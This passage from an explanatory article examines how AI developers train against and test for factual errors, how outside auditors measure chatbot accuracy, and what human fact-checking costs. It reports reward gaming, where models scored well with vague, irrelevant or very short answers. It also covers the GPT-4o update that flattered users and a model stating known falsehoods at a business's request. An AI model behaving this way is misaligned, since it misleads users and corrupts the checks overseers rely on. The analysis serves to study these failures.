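$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the passages contradict nothing in the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penicillin answer with the wrong year scores 0, however many true statements the model adds. It scores 1 if the model corrects the year or leaves it out. "I don't know" also scores 1, so declining to answer is safer than guessing when the model is unsure.

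The researchers compared this binary reward with two others while training Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. One was a graded reward based on VeriScore, a program that extracts checkable claims and looks for support for each. The other was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The chat score in the last column comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the overall quality of answers.

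| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Graded fact-check | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary fact-check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding overall quality made long answers slightly less accurate. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, its quality score rose by only 0.1, because the score depended more on how detailed the answer was. The graded fact-check reduced errors but made the answers worse overall, because the model started making vague or irrelevant statements that were easy to support. The binary reward reduced errors without much loss of quality.

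The model did this mostly by saying less. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On short questions it declined much more often. The shares below follow from the published error rates and the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts of varying obscurity), before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
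| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA (difficult science), before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

When the model had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost its knowledge of the facts. It now expressed doubt more often, but it also withheld some answers that would have been right.

The binary reward also has weaknesses. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too small, the model earned rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers. Because the program checks only for contradictions, an invented detail can earn the full reward if none of the saved pages mention it. Invented details about obscure subjects are most likely to get through.

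### Which gains survive a common test

Research groups tend to test their own methods with their own models, questions and graders, so the published gains are hard to compare. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods and applied them to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two of the methods, FLAME and FactAlign, prepare ranked or labelled answers in advance. FLAME is the method from the previous section that uses the model's own answers for factual prompts. The other three methods, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, score new answers as the model writes them.

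The table gives part of the results. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Biography claims supported | Supported claims per biography | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 12.0 | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
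| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% |

Almost none of the published gains held up. Only two improvements were large enough to rule out chance, both on biographies and after the researchers excluded claims irrelevant to the question. FAITH had a higher share of supported claims, but this came from answers so short that most contained no supported claim. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with detail.

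Some methods increased wrong answers. With FactGRPO, the model declined half as many SimpleQA questions but got few of the extra ones right, so its wrong answers rose from about 15% of all questions to 53%. With FAITH, they rose to 95%. The methods that still produced long answers lost less detail, between 0.3 and 1.9 supported claims per biography.

FLAME did better when the researchers rebuilt it in its original setup, with a much larger model. They reproduced the gain in accuracy, but not the claim that FLAME achieves it without making answers less helpful. A grader preferred FLAME's answers to those from the ordinary training method 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study.

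Rewards based on fact-checks may still work despite these results. Amatya and colleagues used a small model, trained each method only once, and often trained for less time than the original developers had, giving FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. Their five methods did not include the binary reward, so its results still come only from the group that developed it. That group also started from a model that rarely declined to answer, while the Llama model in the comparison already declined most SimpleQA questions, leaving less room to improve it through caution.

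The comparison also found that the rewards often measured something other than accuracy. FactGRPO rewards any supported claim, and 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. FAITH's training favours one-word answers because its training examples are that short.

Careful human checking can expose faults like these. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, the program that graded the long answers. Where their labels matched, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If a developer used such a program as the reward, the model would lose credit for many true claims and could learn to leave them out. A few hundred human fact-checks before training would reveal the problem, but the developer would need to repeat them on the trained model's answers, because training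 reinforces whatever errors the program misses.

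## How developers test accuracy before release, and what outside checkers find

After training, the developer tests the model and publishes some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model. In the accuracy tests that recent cards describe, people do most of their work before the new model writes any answers. They flag errors in older models' answers, write scoring criteria or supply reference answers.

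### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a single test. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an answer as factually wrong, and removed identifying details. It then measured how often a model's answer in the same conversation contained any factual error, and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged.

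Suppose a user flagged the year 1946 in the penicillin answer. A new answer that gives 1945 but names the wrong hospital counts as an error on the first measure only, while one that repeats 1946 counts as an error on both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at the settings where the model reasons least before answering.

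The test uses real users' questions, which is an advantage over trivia. But OpenAI chose conversations that a model had already failed on, and it warns that the error rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

This way of choosing questions can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 50 of those questions are the same. If the test consists of the questions the old model got wrong, the new model will fail half of them, and the old model will fail all of them if it repeats its mistakes. The new model appears to make half as many mistakes, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. OpenAI does not name the earlier models in its description of the test. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, part of its disadvantage may come from the choice of questions.

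An error that no user noticed can't bring a conversation into the test, and the experiments on readers described earlier suggest that people miss many errors. The following invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| Kind of error | Errors in ordinary use | Share that users flag | Errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Hard to notice | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

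If a new model avoids nine tenths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, it will repeat 30 of the 210 flagged errors, a fall of 86%. In ordinary use, its errors will fall by 45%, from 20,000 to 11,000. The other measure counts any error in the new answer, so it can include errors that are hard to notice. But it covers only conversations in which a user complained about something, and a person or a program still has to find the error.

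Users also flag true statements, like the person in an earlier section who took correct replies about vaccines for propaganda. In this section of the card, OpenAI does not say whether anyone confirmed the flagged statements were false, or whether people or a program judged the new answers. It disclosed more about GPT-5 a year earlier, when it published the grader's instructions and reported that people agreed with another of its graders on 75% of claims.

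### Criteria written by physicians

GPT-6 Astra's card also gives scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health that OpenAI introduced in 2025. OpenAI had 262 physicians write scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. A language model reads a new answer and decides which criteria it meets, and the score is

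$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}.$$

Suppose that someone writes that their father's speech has suddenly become slurred and one of his arms is weak, and asks whether he should lie down. The criteria might look like this (they are invented):

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance immediately | +10 | Yes |
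| Explains that these can be signs of a stroke | +5 | Yes |
| Asks the user to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the symptoms pass | −8 | No |

The answer earns 15 of 20 points, or 75%. It loses points for leaving something out, which would not have lowered its claim precision. If it also said that aspirin is safe in any stroke, it would still score 75%, because no criterion covers that claim. The claim is false and dangerous, since bleeding causes some strokes. The physicians can only write criteria for mistakes they anticipate, whereas a fact-checker starts from what the answer says.

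A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. On the main version of HealthBench, the adjustment is 2.99 points for every 500 characters:

$$\text{adjusted}=\text{raw}-2.99\times\frac{\text{length}-2000}{500}$$

It changes the order of the models:

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
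|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest raw score of the four models, and GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted score. Some correction for length is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise raise the score by training a model to ramble. But the size of the correction determines which model ranks first, and a patient might have wanted some of the details it penalises.

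On HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' uses, GPT-6 Astra leads before and after the adjustment, with an adjusted score of 64.7 compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends this version for measuring further progress because it believes the best models' scores on the original are nearing the point where the remaining differences are noise. On a third version, HealthBench Consensus, all five models in the card score between 95.1 and 95.6.

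Developers can also make mistakes when running release tests. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

### Questions with fixed answers

Anthropic relies heavily on short factual questions with reference answers settled in advance, so nobody has to check a new model's answers against the web. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several sets of such questions. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right. Mythos Preview also got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important fields. Another set, ECLeKTic, draws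 its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language and asks them in others.

Results like these depend on how the test treats wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, came first on AA-Omniscience for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding invented ones. The second ranking looks only at the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

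| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Share of failures that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 24 | 6 | 46 | 80% |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 33% |

Model A looks much worse in the last column, although it gives only four more wrong answers than Model B and 30 more right ones. Model B is more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Someone choosing a model for medical questions might care most about that, while someone who will check every answer might prefer Model A. Readers can't make this choice if a model card reports only one of these columns.

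The same trade-off appears in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt (the instructions a business gives the model before the user's question) asked it to and the harm seemed low. A test of bare factual questions would not reveal this, because the model can answer every one correctly and still repeat a false claim when a business asks it to.

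Fixed questions are cheap to reuse and allow a fair comparison between models, but they are a poor test of long answers, where the model chooses what to claim. The reference answers also go out of date, and questions written in 2025 can't include the deadline for registering to vote in 2026.

### Preference as a release test

Some release tests don't use a reference answer. On Chatbot Arena, the voting site that supplied one of the reward models in the previous section, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Before releasing a model, developers often enter it under a code name to see where it ranks. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use, but it scores each model overall rather than each answer.

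Visitors tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so in 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for style. They added measures of style to the formula, such as differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. With length alone, it would be

$$\Pr(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma d)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $d$ is how much longer A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favour length. The operators can estimate $\gamma$ separately from the scores because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others. Suppose that A wins 60% of its votes against B, that its answers are always one unit longer, and that $\gamma$ is 0.25. The uncorrected gap between their scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. After the correction it is about 0.16, which means that A would win only about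 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

The correction can't adjust for false statements. Two penicillin answers that differ only in the year have the same length and formatting, so $d$ is 0 and the votes aren't adjusted. If voters reward an invented detail for sounding well informed, the model that invented it keeps most of the benefit. The correction could even penalize a model for being accurate if its answers are long because they include necessary caveats. This kind of leaderboard measures which answers visitors like, and the earlier experiments give little reason to expect the most accurate model to win.

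Developers also run private versions of this test on their own products, usually by giving a new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update partly because of good results from such a test, then withdrew it within days.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April and published an account of what went wrong on 2 May.

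According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the staff's concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

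Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would treat behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users opt in to try a model before its general release.

The case matters for accuracy because when a model agrees with a mistaken user, it makes a factual error that the user is unlikely to mark down. If the model congratulates someone on a good memory for wrongly believing that the Nobel Prize for penicillin came in 1946, that person will press thumbs-up and won't flag the answer for a later test. The expert testers only talked to the model, without a reference answer or a checklist, but they noticed something that the automated tests had missed. It's unclear how much weight such impressions deserve in general, since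 OpenAI didn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

### Asking the same question every day

Outside organisations test models after release. They usually can't see how a developer trained or tested the model, but they can choose their own questions and have people check the answers.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the British charity's benchmark of AI chatbots. For ten weeks in 2026, its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day. They annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, comparing them with their own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The team judged whether answers were factually accurate, up to date, consistent from day to day, open about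 their sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. The mistakes tended to involve details that short answers leave out. Some models presented old policies or figures as current, and others gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. A few were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

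Asking the same question repeatedly exposes errors that a single run would probably miss. If a chatbot has a 10% chance of getting a question wrong each day, independently of other days, a test that asks once has a 10% chance of catching the error. A test that asks on 70 days has a more than 99.9% chance ($1 - 0.9^{70}$). But repeating a question doesn't test the chatbot on other questions, so with only 22 topics, the benchmark is better at finding inconsistency than at estimating how often chatbots are wrong overall.

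The choice of questions also makes a large difference to the results. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave it misinformation before and after it published articles on those claims. It counted dozens of major errors. That trial concentrated on material that was designed to deceive and was often recent, so its results don't conflict with the benchmark's more favourable ones.

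### Journalists and the news

The largest audit by journalists is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. It worked with the BBC and others, 22 organisations in all, from 18 countries and working in 14 languages. Their journalists reviewed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the shares of answers with a significant problem:

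| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The average in the middle column is about 45%. Gemini's score is high mainly because it attributed information to the wrong source or gave no source at all, which can happen even when every fact in an answer is correct. Other problems were factual errors. Perplexity, for example, stated that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

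The study built on a smaller one by the BBC. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Tech Brew summarises the result as 51% of answers containing errors, but that figure covers much more than false statements, because the journalists also rated impartiality, context, commentary, the separation of fact from opinion and the treatment of BBC material.

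These results are for products from 2024 and 2025, and all four companies have since changed their models. But the journalists had knowledge that a list of reference answers lacks. A reporter who covered a story can recognise an altered quotation or a summary that leaves out the other side's reply.

### Voting rules and candidates

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested what chatbots tell voters. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* describes one of the more detailed tests, which de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit organisation. In June they asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They asked each question once, with web search turned on.

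Before judging any answers, the researchers wrote a full answer to every question, using official state and local websites, and listed what a voter would need to know. A language model then compared each response with this reference and pointed out possible problems. Seven analysts made the final judgments, and analysts independently reviewed a sample of 300 responses to test how consistent the judgments were. They sorted the responses into four main groups:

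| Verdict | Meaning | Share of English responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Current, correct and complete | 71% |
| Incomplete | Correct at its core, but a voter following it could fail | 16% |
| Outdated | Presents old dates or rules as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the reference or invents something | 6% |

(The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. The incomplete responses are harder to notice, and checking each claim would miss what they leave out. Someone could follow correct instructions for voting by mail and still have their ballot rejected because the response omitted a step.

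Accuracy varied widely between models and languages. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete responses 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, compared with 64% and 40% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% and 38% for Muse Spark. Each percentage is based on 150 questions, so the margin of error is roughly five to eight points. The results therefore separate GPT-5.5 from the lowest-scoring models, but not from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 84% in English.

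The researchers also asked leading questions that assumed something false or misleading about elections. No model affirmed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. A language model judged the 600 responses, and analysts checked about 30 of them (5%). They estimated the judging model's accuracy at between 92% and 100%. Even if they had found no errors in 30 responses, its true error rate could still be nearly one in ten.

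In October, The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 of the guides in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many mistakes came from websites whose wrong information also appeared to be AI-generated. Web search usually makes answers more accurate, but here it introduced some of the errors. An automated grader that searches the web could find the same pages and accept them as evidence.

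In another audit, Forum AI, the company behind *NewsBench*, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives examples of errors that few readers would catch, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Gemini put the rise in certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

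### What the companies reply

In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the Forum AI audit by asking to review the underlying data. The request is fair, because a company that can see the answers and verdicts can check whether the errors are its model's or the auditors'. Human verdicts need checking too, as the review of the *NewsBench* specialists showed. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full dataset to researchers on request. Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, though a developer could use them to prepare a model for the next round.

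Companies can also object that auditors haven't tested the product people use. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They reached five of the six models through an API, a connection that lets programs send questions directly to a model. Models reached this way may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company adds to its own app. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, which makes the results for its model, Muse Spark, harder to compare with the others.

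The additions to an app can be substantial. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from the organisation Democracy Works and live results from The Associated Press. A test through the API would probably miss both. Schaul and Duncan note that OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships for reliable election information, but that their chatbots still made significant errors.

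The best way to resolve the dispute is to ask the same questions through both routes on the same day. Answers in the app may depend on who is asking, which complicates an audit. States United's *AI and Elections* compared Google's AI in a private browsing session with the same service on an account whose history suggested distrust of elections. In every condition, Google's AI was inconsistent in directing voters to official state websites. A developer that tests a model without any user history can't find out whether a particular history changes the answers.

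### Why the rates don't line up

By OpenAI's own measure in 2025, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained a major error. Outside audits have reported rates of 29%, 45% and even 90%. It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's figure was too low by a factor of six or more, because the figures count different things. Even within one audit, the rate depends on what counts as a failure:

| Answers | Narrow count | Broad count |
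|---|---|---|
| Voting questions in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 6% inaccurate | 29% inaccurate, outdated or incomplete |
| Election news (Forum AI) | 36% with a factual error | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |

The reported error rate also depends on whether a test counts claims or answers. If 2% of a model's claims are false and its errors are independent, an answer with 15 claims has a $1-0.98^{15}$, or 26%, chance of containing at least one false claim. A developer who counts claims could therefore report 2% and an auditor who counts answers 26%, even if they agreed on every claim.

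The questions differ as well. de la Fuente and colleagues picked states with new laws, court cases and past controversies, where models were most likely to be out of date. They say their findings reflect these riskier conditions, not the whole country. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on ChatGPT-style prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, and GPT-6 Astra on flagged conversations meant to be hard. Even OpenAI's two figures therefore can't show how much its models improved between 2025 and 2026.

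Comparisons within a single audit are safer, because every model gets the same questions and judges. Across all six models, 71% of responses were accurate in English and 55% in Spanish, which is good evidence of a real gap that a developer testing only in English would miss. Repeating an audit with the same questions and standards can also show whether a product is improving. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the coming year and will have to update its benchmark answers as policies change.

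## What human checking costs and where it is worth paying for

The time it takes to check each claim mainly determines how many answers a developer or an auditor can check. Published times range from about ten seconds to several hours.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) reports the fastest pace, about 350 claims an hour. The dataset consists of factual answers in four European languages, averaging fewer than 100 characters. A simple program split them at punctuation marks and common words such as "the", so a claim was often just a few words. Each question also came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer, which saved the annotators most of the searching.

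In the Japanese study by Niwa and colleagues, professional annotators took three minutes per judgment. Three of them judged each of 1,952 claims, for a total of 294 hours. A program had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim, and the annotators went through them in order until they could decide. The researchers left out PDFs because documents of dozens of pages would have taken too long to read.

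The two doctors who worked with Jung and colleagues averaged six minutes per fact. They had the relevant Cochrane review, but they had to understand the clinical evidence in it. For the research reports that Huang and colleagues studied, the evidence for one claim could be scattered over several technical papers, and some claims took hours to check. Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, including three rounds in which specialists rechecked disputed verdicts.

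Suppose that a developer wants one verdict on every claim in 1,000 answers, with 20 claims in each:

| Task | Time per claim | Time for 20,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, page supplied (Dentan and colleagues) | 10 seconds | 57 hours |
| Full claims, possible pages supplied (Niwa and colleagues) | 3 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Health facts, review supplied (Jung and colleagues) | 6 minutes | 2,000 hours |
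| Research reports, several rounds (Huang and colleagues) | 25 minutes | 8,500 hours |

Ordinary chatbot answers are probably closest to the second row. In Jain and colleagues' study, people researched 13 to 25 sentences an hour from Gemini's answers, or two to five minutes per sentence.

### Pay and prices

Hourly pay varies about tenfold. *MRMR* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, paid its annotators a base rate of $7 an hour, in line with what their universities paid teaching assistants. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators for an earlier dataset, RAGTruth, earned $25. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues earned about $30. Freelance fact-checkers at an agency described in Nieman Storyboard's *A new freelance business works like a “dating app for fact-checking”* want at least $30 an hour. ZipRecruiter (2026), a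 job site, put average pay for freelance fact-checking in the United States at $47.71 on 14 June 2026, and its *Freelance Fact Checking* page lists a medical post in New York at $50 to $70.

A developer that hires through a contractor also pays for management. Niwa and colleagues paid $14,632, or about $50 per hour of annotation, which came to $2.50 per judgment and $7.50 per claim.

At three minutes each, checking the 20,000 claims would cost $25,000 at $25 an hour, or $50,000 at the Japanese contract price. Having three people check every claim would raise the cost to $75,000 or $150,000.

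Programs can be far cheaper than human checkers. Dentan and colleagues had two OpenAI models label 34,145 claims for about $50, a job that would have taken a person about 100 hours. Rykov and colleagues spent an estimated $535 on having GPT-4o label roughly 70,000 answers. They guessed that human labels for RAGTruth's 5,934 question-answering examples had cost about $3,000. That guess may be low, because if two people labelled each answer and were paid $25 an hour, $3,000 would have covered only 36 seconds per answer for each of them.

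In both cases the researchers gave the models a text to compare the answer with. A program that has to find its own evidence costs much more. The best checker that Huang and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per sentence, about the same as three minutes of a person's time at $25 an hour. Checking sentences in groups of five cut this to $0.30, and groups of ten cut it to $0.21, with some loss of accuracy. These are March 2026 prices for difficult sentences, for which 25 minutes of a specialist's time would cost more than $12.

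### How precise a sample can be

A developer that only wants to know the error rate doesn't have to check all 20,000 claims. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula. If people check $n$ randomly chosen claims and find that a share $p$ of them are false, the 95% margin of error is

$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an error rate of 5%, at three minutes a claim and $25 an hour, this gives:

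| Claims checked | Margin of error | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±2.7 points | 12.5 hours | $313 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 50 hours | $1,250 |
| 4,000 | ±0.7 points | 200 hours | $5,000 |
| 20,000 | ±0.3 points | 1,000 hours | $25,000 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many claims. A sample of 1,000 is enough to show that the error rate is around 5% rather than 10%, at a twentieth of the cost of checking every claim.

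Comparing two similar models takes many more claims. Suppose that one model gets 5% of claims wrong and the other 4%, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of claims needed from each model is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 6{,}700.$$

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind. Checking 6,700 claims from each model would take 670 hours and cost $16,750. If the second model's error rate were 2.5%, about 900 claims from each would be enough. Giving both models the same questions also reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both. The reduction is larger when the two models' scores rise and fall together more closely.

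### Claims from the same answer

These calculations assume that claims are independent, but errors within one answer tend to cluster. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the resulting biography will be wrong. A checker who has found several such errors learns little about the model's other answers by finding another in the same biography.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For $m$ claims per answer whose correctness has correlation $\rho$, it is

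$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. With an invented correlation of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, the same 1,000 verdicts can have quite different margins:

| How the developer picks 1,000 claims | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
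| 1 from each of 1,000 answers | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 5 from each of 200 answers | 1.4 | 714 | ±1.6 points |
| 20 from each of 50 answers | 2.9 | 345 | ±2.3 points |

Checking one claim per answer is the most precise option, but the checker then has to read a new question and answer for each claim. Checking five claims per answer is only slightly less precise and avoids most of that reading.

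Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real evaluations. In one that used mathematics problems generated from templates, the standard deviation of a model's score (roughly, how much it varied from one set of problems to the next) rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points when 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100 templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, because they are nearly the same. The correlation between programming tasks from the same software project was only about 0.03.

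A developer therefore has to measure the correlation for its own kind of answer. Qiu found that a few earlier systems' results on the programming tasks were enough to plan the test of a typical new system. Ignoring the correlation can make results look more precise than they are. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the estimate that assumed independence.

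With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 4% would take about 19,500 claims from each model instead of 6,700. Checking every claim in the developer's 1,000 answers would cost $25,000 per model and barely be enough to detect that one-percentage-point difference.

### When a check pays for itself

A check of a single claim is worth its cost if

$$p\times c\times H>K,$$

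where $p$ is the chance that the claim is false, $c$ the chance that the checker catches the error, $H$ the harm that catching it would prevent, and $K$ the cost of the check. Here is the rule applied to a quantity in a recipe and to the dose of a drug, with invented figures except for the pay rates:

| | Recipe | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is false | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of catching the error | 80% | 80% |
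| Harm prevented | $10 (a spoiled dinner) | $10,000 (a hospital stay) |
| Expected benefit of checking | $0.40 | $80 |
| Cost of checking | $1.25 (3 minutes at $25 an hour) | $6 (6 minutes at $60 an hour) |

Paying someone to check the drug dose is worthwhile because a wrong dose can put a person in hospital. Checking the recipe isn't worth the money, even though the recipe is five times as likely to be wrong. Nobody can price a hospital stay exactly, but checking the dose would still be worth the money if the estimate of harm were five times too high.

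The estimate of harm has to include everyone who might act on the claim. If 1,000 people will cook from the same recipe, the expected benefit of checking it rises to $400, well above the cost. The subject of an answer is a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. For example, a recipe for home-canned beans can cause botulism if the processing time is too short. Also, $c$ should count only errors that would otherwise get through. If a pharmacist would catch half of the wrong doses anyway, the benefit of the check falls to $40.

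Checkers also reject some true claims. If they reject a share $r$ of them, and losing a true claim costs $L$, the rule becomes

$$p\times c\times H>K+(1-p)\times r\times L.$$

A second review of rejected claims can matter a great deal when most claims are true. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 claims are false, and checkers catch 80% of those but wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. They will reject 800 false claims and 950 true ones. Having a second person review all 1,750 rejections would add about 88 hours to the original 1,000. That is probably a better use of the time than rechecking 1,750 accepted claims, since only about 1% of accepted claims are false.

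### The same hour at three stages

At three minutes per claim, an hour of work produces 20 verdicts. What a developer gains from them depends on where it uses them:

| Stage | What 20 verdicts contribute | What they affect | When they go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | The removal of about one false claim, if 5% are false | Every model tuned on those examples | When the facts change |
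| Preference training | One fifteenth of a 300-claim test of an automated checker | Every answer that the checker scores | When the model starts writing different answers |
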